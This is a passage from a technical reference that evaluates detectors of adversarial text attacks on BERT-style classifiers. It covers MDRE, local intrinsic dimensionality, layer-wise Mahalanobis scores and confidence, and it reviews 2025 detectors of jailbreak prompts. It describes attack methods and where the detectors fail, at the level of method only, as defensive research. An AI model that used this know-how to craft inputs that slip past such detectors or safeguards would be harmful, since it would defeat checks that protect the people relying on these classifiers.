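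Representations also capture meaning imperfectly, so a text can lie far from its neighbours in one model for reasons unrelated to an attack. Liu and colleagues therefore combined several models.

### How MDRE works

The MultiDistance Representation Ensemble Method (MDRE) measures distances in four language models, BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and BART, which are similar in size but were pre-trained in different ways. Liu's code repository, *MDRE* by NaLiuAnna, includes commands for fine-tuning all four on the victim model's task, so that each arranges texts by the labels the victim should predict.

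1. Run the victim model on the training texts, the normal test texts and the adversarial texts, and note the label it gives to each.
2. Compute a representation of every text in one of the four models.
3. For each normal or adversarial text, look at the training texts to which the victim gave the same label, find the nearest one, and record the Euclidean (straight-line) distance to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in the other three models, so that each text has four distances, d₁ to d₄.
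5. Train a logistic regression on 80% of the texts to tell adversarial from normal ones, and measure its accuracy on the other 20%.

The regression computes

p(adversarial) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄)))

and flags a text if the result exceeds 0.5. Training sets the five weights. Here is an invented example with weights of 0.9 for BERT, 0.7 for RoBERTa, 0.1 for XLNet and 0.5 for BART, and w₀ = −6.

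| Invented text | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | BART | p(adversarial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 2.1 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| Altered review 1 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 0.96 |
| Altered review 2 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 0.92 |

BERT's distance alone would hardly separate the second altered review from the ordinary one, but RoBERTa's and BART's distances make the difference clear. An ensemble should help in cases like this.

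In the published algorithm, the label in step 3 always comes from the victim model, even when the distance comes from another model. Suppose BERT misclassifies an altered positive review as negative, but RoBERTa classifies it correctly. RoBERTa's representation of the review probably lies among positive reviews, but MDRE measures its distance to reviews that BERT classifies as negative. That distance can be large because the two models classify the text differently, even if the text is on the data manifold.

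A logistic regression learns the sign of each weight, so the detector would work just as well if adversarial texts lay closer to their neighbours than normal texts do, because the weights would then be negative. Liu and colleagues report accuracies but not average distances or weights, so their results show that the distances differ, but not directly that adversarial texts are farther away.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality in BERT's layers

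Liu and colleagues also adapted LID, the measure used to detect adversarial images, which reflects how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. They took the vector of BERT's first token, [CLS], after each of the twelve layers, estimated the LID of each vector from its nearest neighbours, and trained a logistic regression on the twelve estimates. They tried every even number of neighbours from 10 to 40, as well as 100 and 1,000.

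The LID detector uses only one language model, but it uses every layer and doesn't restrict the neighbours to one predicted label. LID depends on the ratios between distances, so doubling every distance leaves it unchanged but doubles MDRE's inputs. The two detectors can therefore respond to different properties of the same text.

### The experiment

The victim was a BERT classifier, which Liu and colleagues trained separately for two tasks. For IMDB, they used 20,000 film reviews for training, 5,000 for validation and 25,000 for testing. The reviews average 262 words. MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences averaging 34 words in total, and the classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The 9,832 MultiNLI test pairs come from sources that don't appear in the training data. The victim correctly classified 92.9% of the IMDB test texts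 and 82.0% of the MultiNLI ones, and Liu and colleagues attacked only these.

They used the character-level, word-level and back-translation attacks described earlier. The word-level attack could make up to 102 substitutions in a review and 51 in a sentence pair. They fixed each word's list of substitutes in advance so that the meaning could not drift through successive substitutions. The attacks produced the following numbers of adversarial texts.

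| Task | Texts attacked | Character-level | Word-level | Phrase-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 23,226 | 12,299 | 9,627 | 6,315 |
| MultiNLI | 8,062 | 7,028 | 3,240 | 4,340 |

For each attack, the data consisted of the adversarial texts and their originals, so random guessing would be right half the time. Each detector was trained on examples of the same attack it was tested on. Ma and colleagues tested their image detector on attacks missing from its training data, but Liu and colleagues report no such test for text.

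They compared their detectors with three others. One uses the probability a language model gives to the text. DISP looks for tampered words, predicts a vector for each original word, and replaces the tampered word with the word nearest that vector. FGWS replaces rare words with more common synonyms and flags the text if the victim model's confidence changes by more than a threshold. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

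| Task | Detector | Character-level | Word-level | Phrase-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Language model | 50.0 | 49.7 | 48.4 |
| IMDB | DISP | 89.4 | 77.1 | – |
| IMDB | FGWS | – | 79.6 | – |
| IMDB | LID | 91.4 | 84.1 | 90.9 |
| IMDB | MDRE | 91.9 | 75.6 | 95.1 |
| MultiNLI | Language model | 49.3 | 47.1 | 50.0 |
| MultiNLI | DISP | 75.0 | 61.4 | – |
| MultiNLI | FGWS | – | 61.3 | – |
| MultiNLI | LID | 73.3 | 58.5 | 61.5 |
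| MultiNLI | MDRE | 70.2 | 63.2 | 68.1 |

The gaps in the table mark attacks that the detectors were not designed for. FGWS, for instance, needs synonyms, which it has trouble finding for misspelled words, so *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also leaves it out of character-level comparisons.

Liu and colleagues conclude that LID and MDRE outperform the other detectors except on character-level attacks on MultiNLI. This is true of the better of the two in each column, but not always of both. On word-level attacks on IMDB, MDRE is behind DISP, FGWS and LID, and LID beats it by 8.4 points using a single language model. Across all six columns, MDRE averages 77.3% and LID 76.6%.

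An accuracy of 75.6% is also of limited use when adversarial reviews are rare. Liu and colleagues do not give separate false positive rates, but if MDRE made errors at the same rate on normal and adversarial reviews, it would wrongly flag about 24% of normal reviews. On a website where one review in a hundred is adversarial, only about 3% of the flagged reviews would be adversarial.

### How fair the comparisons were

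The language model's detection scores near 50% are weak evidence of whether the adversarial texts were odd as language. Liu and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of all the words in a text, so the result depended heavily on length. If each word had a probability of 0.01, the product would be 10⁻⁶⁸ for a sentence pair of average length and 10⁻⁵²⁴ for an average review. A logistic regression can hardly separate texts using numbers so close to zero, and in practice the detector classified almost every text as normal. It failed even on character-level attacks, which produce obvious misspellings. Averaging the log probabilities, as perplexity does, would have been a fairer test.

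Liu and colleagues judged DISP by a stricter criterion than the other detectors. DISP is designed to repair texts, so they counted an adversarial text as detected only if the victim gave the repaired version its original label, even if DISP had found the tampered words. Its component for finding those words had an F1 of 95.1% on IMDB and 97.7% on MultiNLI against the attacks its developers used, so at least some of its errors here probably came from the repair.

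In an appendix, Liu and colleagues show how the detectors fail on individual word-level examples. One attack changed "It's possible to store words" to the ungrammatical "It's possible to shopping words". MDRE, LID and DISP caught the change, but FGWS missed it because "shopping" occurs 1,153 times in the training data, well above FGWS's cutoff of 92 for rare words. Another attack changed "Profits declined" to "Profits dipped", which is ordinary English. LID missed this one, but MDRE caught it, and so did FGWS because "dipped" occurs only 45 times.

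The third example is harder to reconcile with the idea that distance grows with the amount of tampering. The victim model had been 90% confident in the original label, so the attack had to change many words, and one sentence became "I thought further alter can support me improvement even more". Only LID detected the attack. Liu and colleagues suggest that MDRE failed because the other sentence was already ungrammatical before the attack. Three examples are too few to show how common such failures are, but this one shows that a heavily damaged text can still pass MDRE's distance test.

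### How much the ensemble adds

To test whether combining models helps, Liu and colleagues also trained MDRE with one language model at a time. The last two columns below, calculated for this reference, show how many percentage points the full ensemble gains over the best single model and the standard error of the ensemble's accuracy.

| Task and attack | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | BART | All four | Gain | Standard error |
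|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, character | 89.4 | 86.1 | 72.3 | 89.5 | 91.9 | +2.4 | 0.4 |
| IMDB, word | 75.4 | 66.5 | 59.6 | 68.6 | 75.6 | +0.2 | 0.7 |
| IMDB, phrase | 91.3 | 92.9 | 78.2 | 93.3 | 95.1 | +1.8 | 0.4 |
| MultiNLI, character | 61.0 | 68.5 | 63.2 | 68.2 | 70.2 | +1.6 | 0.9 |
| MultiNLI, word | 59.0 | 59.0 | 62.3 | 63.7 | 63.2 | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| MultiNLI, phrase | 63.8 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 68.1 | +0.7 | 1.1 |

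The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n test texts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For word-level attacks on IMDB, the accuracy is 75.6% and the test set is 20% of 19,254 texts, or about 3,851. The standard error is therefore √(0.756 × 0.244 / 3,851), or 0.7 percentage points.

A gain is the difference between two accuracies, each with its own sampling error. If the ensemble and the single model had separate test sets, the standard error of the gain would be about 1.4 times the figure in the table. With a shared test set it would usually be smaller, because both detectors tend to fail on the same texts. Even with separate test sets, the gain on IMDB would be about four standard errors for character-level attacks and nearly three for phrase-level attacks, so both gains are probably real. The gain on character-level attacks on MultiNLI is borderline. The other three gains are too small to distinguish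 from chance.

Comparing the ensemble with the best single model may be slightly unfair to the ensemble, since nobody knows in advance which model will be best. BART is the best single model in four of the six rows but is 6.8 points behind BERT on word-level attacks on IMDB. BART is also the best fixed choice, averaging 75.1% across all six rows, about two points below the ensemble's 77.3%. With the ensemble, users also don't have to choose a model.

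The table also shows that detection can be more accurate with another model's representations than with the victim model's own. On MultiNLI, BERT has the lowest accuracy on character-level and phrase-level attacks and ties for the lowest on word-level ones. Replacing BERT with the best other model there raises accuracy by 3.6 to 7.5 points, more than adding the remaining models does.

Four distances may add so little because they are correlated. Suppose each distance follows a normal distribution with the same spread for ordinary and adversarial texts, and the two averages lie δ standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them has an accuracy of Φ(δ/2), where Φ is the normal distribution function. If we add up four such distances and each pair has correlation ρ, the averages of the sum lie 2δ/√(1 + 3ρ) standard deviations apart. The separation doubles if the distances are independent,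 but grows by only 8% if their correlation is 0.8.

For phrase-level attacks on MultiNLI, the single models average 65.3%. Four independent signals of that strength would reach about 78% together, but MDRE reaches 68.1%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between the models' distances. This estimate is rough because the distances may not be normally distributed and the regression doesn't weight them equally. Still, we should expect some correlation, since all four models learned the same task from the same texts.

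### Most word-level examples fool only one model

Liu and colleagues also checked how often other classifiers gave the adversarial texts their original, supposedly correct label. The victim never does, because the texts are constructed to make it mislabel them. One of the other classifiers was a second BERT, fine-tuned with a different random seed and a different order of training texts. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

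| Task and attack | BERT, retrained | RoBERTa | XLNet | BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, character | 36.6 | 86.1 | 57.7 | 82.9 |
| IMDB, word | 70.0 | 87.1 | 79.2 | 84.3 |
| IMDB, phrase | 18.3 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 30.1 |
| MultiNLI, character | 48.5 | 71.0 | 66.7 | 64.6 |
| MultiNLI, word | 68.6 | 70.7 | 68.7 | 63.0 |
| MultiNLI, phrase | 28.0 | 39.0 | 37.0 | 33.3 |

On word-level attacks on IMDB, accuracy rises from zero for the victim to 70% for the second BERT, though Liu and colleagues describe the second model's accuracy as only slightly higher. This is a large change for a model with the same design and training data, and it shows that most of these texts depend on details of the victim's particular weights. The attack stops as soon as the label changes, so many of its texts probably lie just across the victim's decision boundary, which retraining moves a little.

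By contrast, more than 80% of the back-translated texts from IMDB also fool the second BERT, and about two-thirds fool each of the other models, although the attack queried only the victim model. Either the models share a weakness for translated text, or the translation changed the meaning, so that the "wrong" label is sometimes right. Liu and colleagues report no human check of the labels that could distinguish between these explanations.

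### A detector that only compares labels

If most word-level examples don't fool RoBERTa, we could flag every text on which RoBERTa and the victim disagree. MDRE already runs both models, so this would require no extra model runs. Liu and colleagues did not test such a rule, but we can calculate limits on its accuracy from their tables.

IMDB has only two labels, and the victim misclassifies every adversarial text in the data, so RoBERTa disagrees with the victim on these texts exactly when RoBERTa is right. On word-level attacks, the rule therefore catches the adversarial texts that RoBERTa classifies correctly, which are 87.1% of the total. The victim classifies every normal text in the data correctly, so the rule wrongly flags only the normal texts that RoBERTa misclassifies, and it flags all of them.

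The tables don't give RoBERTa's errors on these particular normal texts, but they can be bounded. RoBERTa labels 95.32% of the 25,000 normal test reviews correctly, so it makes 1,170 errors. In the worst case, all of them fall among the 9,627 originals in the word-level data, for a false positive rate of 12.2%. In the best case, none do. Since the data contain equal numbers of normal and adversarial texts, the accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of normal texts that pass:

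- worst case: (87.1 + 87.8) / 2 = 87.5%
- best case: (87.1 + 100) / 2 = 93.6%

MDRE's accuracy on the same attack is 75.6%, and LID's is 84.1%. Even in the worst case, comparing two labels would beat both.

The calculation differs slightly for MultiNLI because it has three labels. RoBERTa can be wrong and still disagree with the victim, so the tables give a lower limit but no useful upper limit.

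| Task and attack | Labels disagree (%) | MDRE (%) | LID (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, character | 88.3 to 93.1 | 91.9 | 91.4 |
| IMDB, word | 87.5 to 93.6 | 75.6 | 84.1 |
| IMDB, phrase | 56.9 to 66.1 | 95.1 | 90.9 |
| MultiNLI, character | at least 76.2 | 70.2 | 73.3 |
| MultiNLI, word | at least 65.2 | 63.2 | 58.5 |
| MultiNLI, phrase | at least 54.4 | 68.1 | 61.5 |

A retrained copy of the victim BERT might be enough to detect word-level attacks. If the copy is as accurate as the victim on normal reviews, flagging reviews on which the two disagree would score between 75.8% and 85.0% on IMDB, compared with 75.6% for MDRE.

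*Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (2022) describes a detector of this kind, which compares the probabilities from two models instead of only their labels. It flags a text if the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, exceeds a threshold. Suppose one model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.55. They agree on the label, but the divergence is 0.41. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.94, it would be 0.001. The detector can therefore catch some texts that fool both models, and the paper includes an example.

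MDRE makes poor use of the information in its own models when detecting word-level attacks. RoBERTa labels 87% of the altered IMDB reviews correctly, but a detector based on RoBERTa's distances is right only 66.5% of the time. One possible reason is that when the victim model labels an altered positive review negative, MDRE compares it with every training review that the victim labeled negative, and some of those may really be positive. RoBERTa would probably place them among the positive reviews, and a single one near the altered review is enough to make the distance small.

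With back-translation, by contrast, RoBERTa labels only 32% of the altered reviews correctly, yet its distances detect the attack with 92.9% accuracy. Disagreement between models therefore can't explain MDRE's success here. The altered reviews must differ from ordinary ones in a way that affects the distances even when RoBERTa makes the same mistake as the victim.

### Translation or error?

The adversarial and normal texts in the phrase-level experiment differ in two ways. All the adversarial texts, and none of the normal ones, have been machine-translated. The victim also misclassifies all the adversarial texts and classifies all the normal ones correctly. The following table groups the IMDB reviews by whether they were translated and whether the victim classifies them correctly.

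| | Victim is right | Victim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 6,315 used as normal | 1,774 left out |
| Back-translated text | left out | 6,315 used as adversarial |

A detector could reach 95% accuracy by recognising translated text, the victim model's errors, or something specific to adversarial texts. Telling these apart would require running the trained detector on the texts that Liu and colleagues left out.

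Back-translated reviews that keep their label should be easy to get, because the attack failed on 16,911 of the 23,226 reviews. If MDRE also flagged most of these, it would be detecting translation rather than successful attacks. The distances might still show that translated text lies off the manifold of ordinary reviews, but that would no longer explain why the victim model misclassifies some translated reviews and not others.

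The accuracies on IMDB give some reason to suspect this. MDRE does best where the attack rewrites the whole text, slightly worse where it may make up to 256 character edits, and much worse where it replaces a limited number of words. We would expect this order if the distances mainly reflected how much of the text had changed. The character and word attacks lack the corresponding controls, which would be random misspellings and random synonyms that leave the label unchanged. Feinman and colleagues had already taken this precaution for image detectors by counting images with random noise as normal.

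Shill (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, points out that most earlier evaluations of AI-text detectors altered only the machine-written texts and compared them with untouched human ones, although people routinely run their own writing through grammar checkers and formatting tools. One detector appeared to improve when only the machine-written texts were altered, but its performance collapsed when Shill altered the human texts as well.

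The other missing group consists of ordinary texts that the victim gets wrong without any attack. There were 1,774 of these in IMDB and 1,770 in MultiNLI. We have good reason to think that a distance like MDRE's could pick them out, because Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, built a score for finding ordinary errors from almost the same measurement. Their trust score is

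trust = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class).

An optional first step removes training examples in sparsely populated regions, so that a few outliers don't distort the distances. The trust score's denominator is close to what MDRE measures in each model. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the correctly labelled review A has a trust score of 2.1/0.1, or 21, while review B, which the classifier wrongly calls negative, has a score of 0.3/1.7, or 0.18. The score depends only on where B lies, so an unaltered review at the same point would have the same score.

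Jiang and colleagues found that a low trust score identified misclassified examples more precisely than the classifier's own confidence, though the advantage was less reliable in high-dimensional spaces. The advantage also depended on the representation, and later layers of a deep network generally worked better. They proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, a low score means the classifier probably disagrees with the best possible classifier. Such a disagreement isn't always an error, because even the best possible classifier misclassifies some ambiguous examples.

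Later work on text also uses the same scores for both purposes. *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2022) lists ordinary errors, adversarial attacks and out-of-distribution inputs as targets for one family of methods. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) reports that distance and density scores detect out-of-distribution inputs well, but only sometimes help decide when a classifier should decline to answer. Distance may therefore miss some ordinary errors, and only a test on the misclassified reviews would show how many MDRE flags.

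A detector that catches ordinary errors as well as attacks may be welcome to someone who runs a classifier, but its success would be weak evidence for the off-manifold premise. An ordinary misclassified review comes from the same distribution as the other reviews, so if MDRE gave it the same score as an adversarial one, a high score would not show that a text is out-of-distribution.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality in later detectors

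In 2025, researchers used LID and related measures to detect prompts that try to make a language model ignore its safeguards. Unlike the adversarial examples discussed so far, these prompts needn't change a classifier's label or preserve the meaning of an original text. But the same question arises about what the detector recognises.

In *CurvaLID*, Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025) first calculated LID for each word, using the other words in the prompt as neighbours. The averages were around 10 for most collections of prompts, both harmless and adversarial. The nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and common words such as articles, which convey little about the content, and removing these did not help enough.

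They then represented each prompt as a single point, as Liu and colleagues had done with BERT's front marker. They trained a small network to tell four collections of harmless prompts apart, took its representation of each prompt, and estimated LID from the average distance μ to the nearest neighbours and the distance w to the furthest of them. The estimate is essentially μ/(w − μ). For neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 this is 2.5/1.5, or 1.7, the same as with the formula in the previous section. The average score was 3.5 for harmless prompts and 19.5 for adversarial ones. (Yung and colleagues' printed formula has the number of neighbours as an extra factor, which affects all scores equally.)

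A classifier that used only this score reached 95% accuracy. Adding a measure of how sharply the representation changes direction from word to word raised accuracy to over 99%. However, the harmless test prompts in the main experiment came from the same four collections that the network had learned to recognise, while the adversarial prompts came from four others. A high LID could therefore mean only that a prompt comes from an unfamiliar collection. Testing harmless prompts from a collection the network had not learned would help check this.

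Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, were able to detect malicious prompts from the words within each prompt. They ran prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens through Llama 3 8B, a language model with 32 layers, and estimated the intrinsic dimension of each prompt's token vectors at every layer. A logistic regression on these estimates, trained on 80% of the prompts, distinguished malicious prompts from harmless ones with 90% to 94% accuracy on three datasets. On prompts of 100 to 200 tokens, accuracy fell to between 60% and 89%.

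The length restriction matters because Yung and colleagues had found that a related estimate, calculated for the whole prompt, mostly tracked prompt length, with a correlation of 0.92. Viswanathan and colleagues' estimate may also partly measure how unusual the wording is, because it was higher for prompts whose next words were hard for the model to predict, and it peaked higher when the researchers shuffled the words. A detector that instead used the uncertainty of the model's predictions at each layer was more accurate on two of the three datasets, but far less accurate on the third, at 65% compared with 92%.

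The source of the texts is a problem for at least one dataset here too. That dataset contained only malicious prompts, so Viswanathan and colleagues took the harmless texts from the Pile, a general collection of writing from 22 sources. A classifier could do well on it by distinguishing prompts from other kinds of text. But the classifier transferred fairly well between datasets, which would be surprising if it had learned only the peculiarities of one source.

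## Adversarial text compared, layer by layer, with text from another source

If all the adversarial texts in a test come from an unfamiliar collection, a detector can score well by recognising the collection. In *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, Chiang and Lee (2022) gave the same classifiers normal texts, adversarial texts and, separately, unaltered texts from other sources. They asked whether adversarial texts are just one kind of out-of-distribution text. The answer matters because a classifier of film reviews shouldn't label a news story at all, but an operator who knows that a review is adversarial can try to restore the original wording and classify that.

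### Three kinds of text

Chiang and Lee used three datasets as home data, meaning the data a classifier was trained on: IMDB film reviews, the much shorter film reviews of SST-2, and AG-News, a set of news stories in four categories. For each classifier, they used the other two datasets and Yelp restaurant reviews as outside text. They acknowledge that this definition of "outside" is loose, because IMDB and SST-2 differ more in length than in subject.

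The adversarial texts came from Yoo and colleagues' benchmark of TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj attacks, and had fooled classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa. Chiang and Lee sampled 500 texts of each kind, but TF-adj succeeds so rarely that for BERT they had only 40 TF-adj texts from SST-2 and 172 from AG-News.

Chiang and Lee split the successful attacks into two halves, taking the altered texts from one half and the originals from the other to serve as normal texts. Where there were too few normal texts, they added originals from failed attacks. No adversarial text was therefore compared with its own original. Nearly all the normal texts were ones that the classifier had labelled correctly and on which the attack had succeeded. The normal set thus contains no ordinary classification errors, and it probably contains more borderline texts than a random sample would.

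### Word frequencies

Chiang and Lee first compared the texts by their words alone. They counted the tokens in each text, gave more weight to tokens that occur in few training texts, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting vector and the average vector of the training texts.

When texts were scored by word frequencies with IMDB as home data, SST-2 reviews scored much lower than normal reviews. Reviews altered by PWWS scored about the same as normal ones, as expected, since the attacks replaced fewer than a quarter of the words. But with AG-News as home data, IMDB reviews were closer to the average news story than other news stories were. This may be because long reviews contain more of the common words that dominate an average. With SST-2 as home data and AG-News as outside text, the scores of normal, adversarial and outside text all overlapped. Word frequencies are therefore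 a poor way to detect out-of-distribution text, and an even worse way to detect adversarial text.

### Scores at twelve layers

For the second comparison, Chiang and Lee fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class at each of the classifier's twelve layers, using 4,000 training texts per class and one covariance matrix for all classes. The score of text x at layer *l* is

S_l(x) = max over c of −½ [ ln|Σ_l| + (h_l(x) − μ_{l,c})ᵀ Σ_l⁻¹ (h_l(x) − μ_{l,c}) ],

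where h_l(x) is the front marker's vector at that layer, μ_{l,c} is the mean vector of class c and Σ_l is the covariance matrix. A higher score means a more normal text. The term ln|Σ_l| is the same for every text at a given layer, so the score ranks texts by their Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, as Lee and colleagues had done for images.

Text from another source was already distinguishable from normal text at the first layer for every combination of datasets. Layer 2 separated the two best, with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the worst case. In deeper layers, the result depended on the source. For the IMDB classifier, SST-2 and Yelp reviews came to resemble normal reviews, while news stories remained distinguishable. We would expect this if the last layers keep mainly what the classifier needs to choose a label, since praise for a restaurant is similar to praise for a film.

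Adversarial text showed nearly the opposite pattern. In the early layers, its scores were too similar to those of normal text to tell the two apart. The AUROC rose abruptly around layer 10 and was usually highest at the last layer. There it was at least about 0.8 for TextFooler and PWWS in most cases, and at least 0.7 for BAE. The pattern was the same for BERT and RoBERTa and for all three home datasets. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens, instead of using the front marker's vector, gave the same pattern less clearly.

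### Confidence

For the third measurement, Chiang and Lee used only the classifier's confidence, not distances. Confidence was mostly close to 1 for normal texts but spread over the whole possible range for adversarial texts, from 0.5 to 1 with two labels and from 0.25 to 1 with four. The table shows the AUROC when low confidence is treated as a sign of adversarial text.

| Attack | IMDB, BERT | IMDB, RoBERTa | SST-2, BERT | SST-2, RoBERTa | AG-News, BERT | AG-News, RoBERTa |
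|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| PWWS | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| BAE | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| TF-adj | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

As Chiang and Lee point out, an attacker only wants a wrong label, and a classifier can be wrong with high confidence. But these four attacks stop at the first label change, so they tend to end near the decision boundary. This may also explain why confidence detects the first three attacks better on IMDB than on SST-2. In a long review, each replacement changes the probabilities a little, while in a short one, a single replacement can move the text well past the boundary. An attacker who keeps searching can raise the confidence on purpose. The attack in the 2025 paper *Confidence Elicitation* asks a large language model to state its confidence and tracks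 the answer as replacements accumulate, even beyond the boundary.

TF-adj is the exception on IMDB. Chiang and Lee attribute its poor last-layer results on some datasets to the small number of texts, but a small sample makes an AUROC imprecise rather than low. On IMDB they had 500 TF-adj texts for BERT, and confidence still reached only 0.82. The choice of normal texts is a more likely cause. TF-adj allows only very close synonyms, so it probably succeeds mainly on reviews the classifier was already unsure about, and the normal set consisted of the originals of those reviews. Yoo and colleagues, who selected normal texts differently, had reached 0.987 with their density score for the same attack and type of classifier. Chiang and Lee's remark that confidence is equally powerful therefore doesn't hold for every attack.

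Leaving ordinary errors out of the normal set makes confidence a better detector of adversarial text, because classifiers are often unsure about texts they get wrong. Suppose that a classifier gets 7% of normal reviews wrong, as Liu and colleagues' BERT does, and is as unsure about them as about adversarial reviews. By this reference's arithmetic, including those errors would lower an AUROC of 0.98 only to about 0.95. But if one review in a hundred is adversarial, there would be about seven ordinary errors for every adversarial review, and confidence would not separate the two.

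### A detector in two stages

Chiang and Lee combined these findings into a detector that sorts texts into three groups:

1. Compute the score at layer 2. If it is below a threshold, call the text outside text and stop.
2. Otherwise look at the classifier's confidence. If it is below a second threshold, call the text adversarial.
3. Call everything else normal.

Each threshold is the value that 5% of a separate sample of home texts fell below, so setting it requires no examples of attacks or outside text. Each stage then rejects about 5% of the normal texts, so roughly 90% should pass both.

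With BERT, the detector's accuracy ranged from 53% to 92%, where random guessing would give 33% on equal numbers of each kind of text. The 92% is misleading because it comes from SST-2 and TF-adj, where the test set contained only 40 adversarial texts alongside 500 normal and 500 outside ones. A detector that missed every adversarial text and classified the rest correctly would have scored 96% there. Where all three groups had 500 texts, the best accuracy was 91%, for TextFooler on IMDB.

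The fixed thresholds also hurt the first stage more than one would expect from its AUROC. Layer 2 separates Yelp reviews from IMDB reviews and their altered versions with an AUROC of 0.96, but accuracy is 8 to 11 percentage points lower with Yelp as the outside text than with AG-News. Only the outside text, a third of the test set, differs between the two cases. By this reference's calculation, the share of outside text that the first stage misses must therefore be about 25 to 32 percentage points higher for Yelp than for AG-News.

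### What the late appearance means for the premise

By this score, adversarial texts stand out in the last three layers, where a fine-tuned classifier forms its decision, but not in the early layers, where text from another source does. This counts against the simplest version of the off-manifold premise, in which the classifier fails because an attack produces text unlike its training data.

Readers can often see that something is wrong with a text whose early-layer score is normal. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in AG-News stories from the same benchmark. About 20% of the replacements were synonyms of the original word in the sense it had in the sentence, while 75% were synonyms of another sense. For example, in "I highly recommend it", "commend" would fit, but WordNet also lists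 "urge", which belongs to a different sense of "recommend". A program guessed the sense of each word, and its mistakes could make the share of good synonyms look too low. Human judgements support the finding, however. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) combined human ratings of individual replacements with a probabilistic analysis and estimated that 96% to 99% of the attacks they studied did not preserve the meaning.

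Adversarial representations are often far from all training data in the last layers, but not in the early ones. But a text near the decision boundary lies between the classes, so if the classes form compact clusters at the last layer, the text is far from both. The last-layer score and the confidence may then measure the same thing. This would fit Chiang and Lee's observation that confidence generally detects attacks better than the last-layer score does.

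The layer scores barely test the third claim, that an adversarial text lies far from the class the classifier assigns it to. The formula uses the nearest class, so in the two-dimensional example it would compare the adversarial review B with the positive class, not the negative class it was assigned to. An altered review could stay among the positive reviews through the middle layers and score as normal, yet still be an outlier among the negative ones. Liu and colleagues' version of the premise is about the distance to the assigned class, so Chiang and Lee's results don't refute it.

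### Whether the early layers are too coarse

Adversarial texts may still be slightly off the manifold from the start, with a score for the whole text too coarse to show it. If normal texts follow a Gaussian distribution in BERT's 768 dimensions, their squared Mahalanobis distances average 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. An attack that moves every text by three standard deviations in one particular direction adds only 9 to that average. By this reference's calculation, the Mahalanobis score would then have an AUROC of about 0.56, while a detector that used only the right direction would reach 0.98. An AUROC near chance therefore doesn't rule out a large shift in one direction.

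There is also evidence of small shifts in early layers. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) reports on 500 texts in which researchers replaced the tokens whose replacement disturbed the input least. In a twelve-layer BERT, the distance between the original and altered texts grew at every layer except the last. An early shift could therefore become visible only after the network amplifies it. However, these are raw distances, and a shift becomes easier to detect only if it grows faster than the ordinary spread of the texts.

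Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, fitted a Gaussian distribution to the vectors of individual tokens from 1,000 ordinary English sentences, and scored new sentences by adding up how improbable their tokens' vectors were. They then compared the scores within pairs of sentences, most of which differed by one word, and divided the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. Small shifts are easier to detect this way than by comparing unrelated texts, because pairing removes most of the ordinary variation between sentences.

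In RoBERTa, grammatical errors such as "The cats won't eating the food" raised the score from about layer 3 or 4. Errors of meaning, such as cats that won't "bake" the food, generally raised it only from about layer 9. Sentences that were merely implausible, such as one in which a customer serves a waitress, did not raise it at any layer. In the lowest layers of all three models tested, the score mostly reflected how rare a word was. Synonym attacks often replace common words with rarer ones, which the detector FGWS exploits, and this suggests that the attacks should leave traces in these layers. The traces may be visible in the vectors of the replacement words even when the front marker's vector looks normal.

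The same results also suggest another explanation for the late appearance of adversarial text. Li and colleagues used models without fine-tuning for classification, so there was no classification decision to form, yet errors of meaning appeared at about the same depth as Chiang and Lee's adversarial texts. A synonym of the wrong sense is an error of meaning, so it may appear late because RoBERTa processes meaning in context late. This explanation is weaker for BERT, where Chiang and Lee also found the late rise but Li and colleagues' method hardly registered errors of meaning at any layer.

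An experiment could separate these possibilities with a control group that Chiang and Lee did not have. For each adversarial text, researchers would take the original and replace the same number of words using the same synonym lists, keeping only versions that barely change the classifier's confidence and leave its label the same. They would then score every replaced word at every layer and compare it with the word it replaced. If the early layers show a clear difference for both the attacks and the harmless replacements, the wording was already odd there and the whole-text score was too coarse to detect it. If they show no difference for either, the early layers encode the replacements as normal. A difference in the last layers would reflect the classifier's decision if only the attacks showed it, or the text's meaning if the harmless replacements showed it just as strongly.

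### Larger language models

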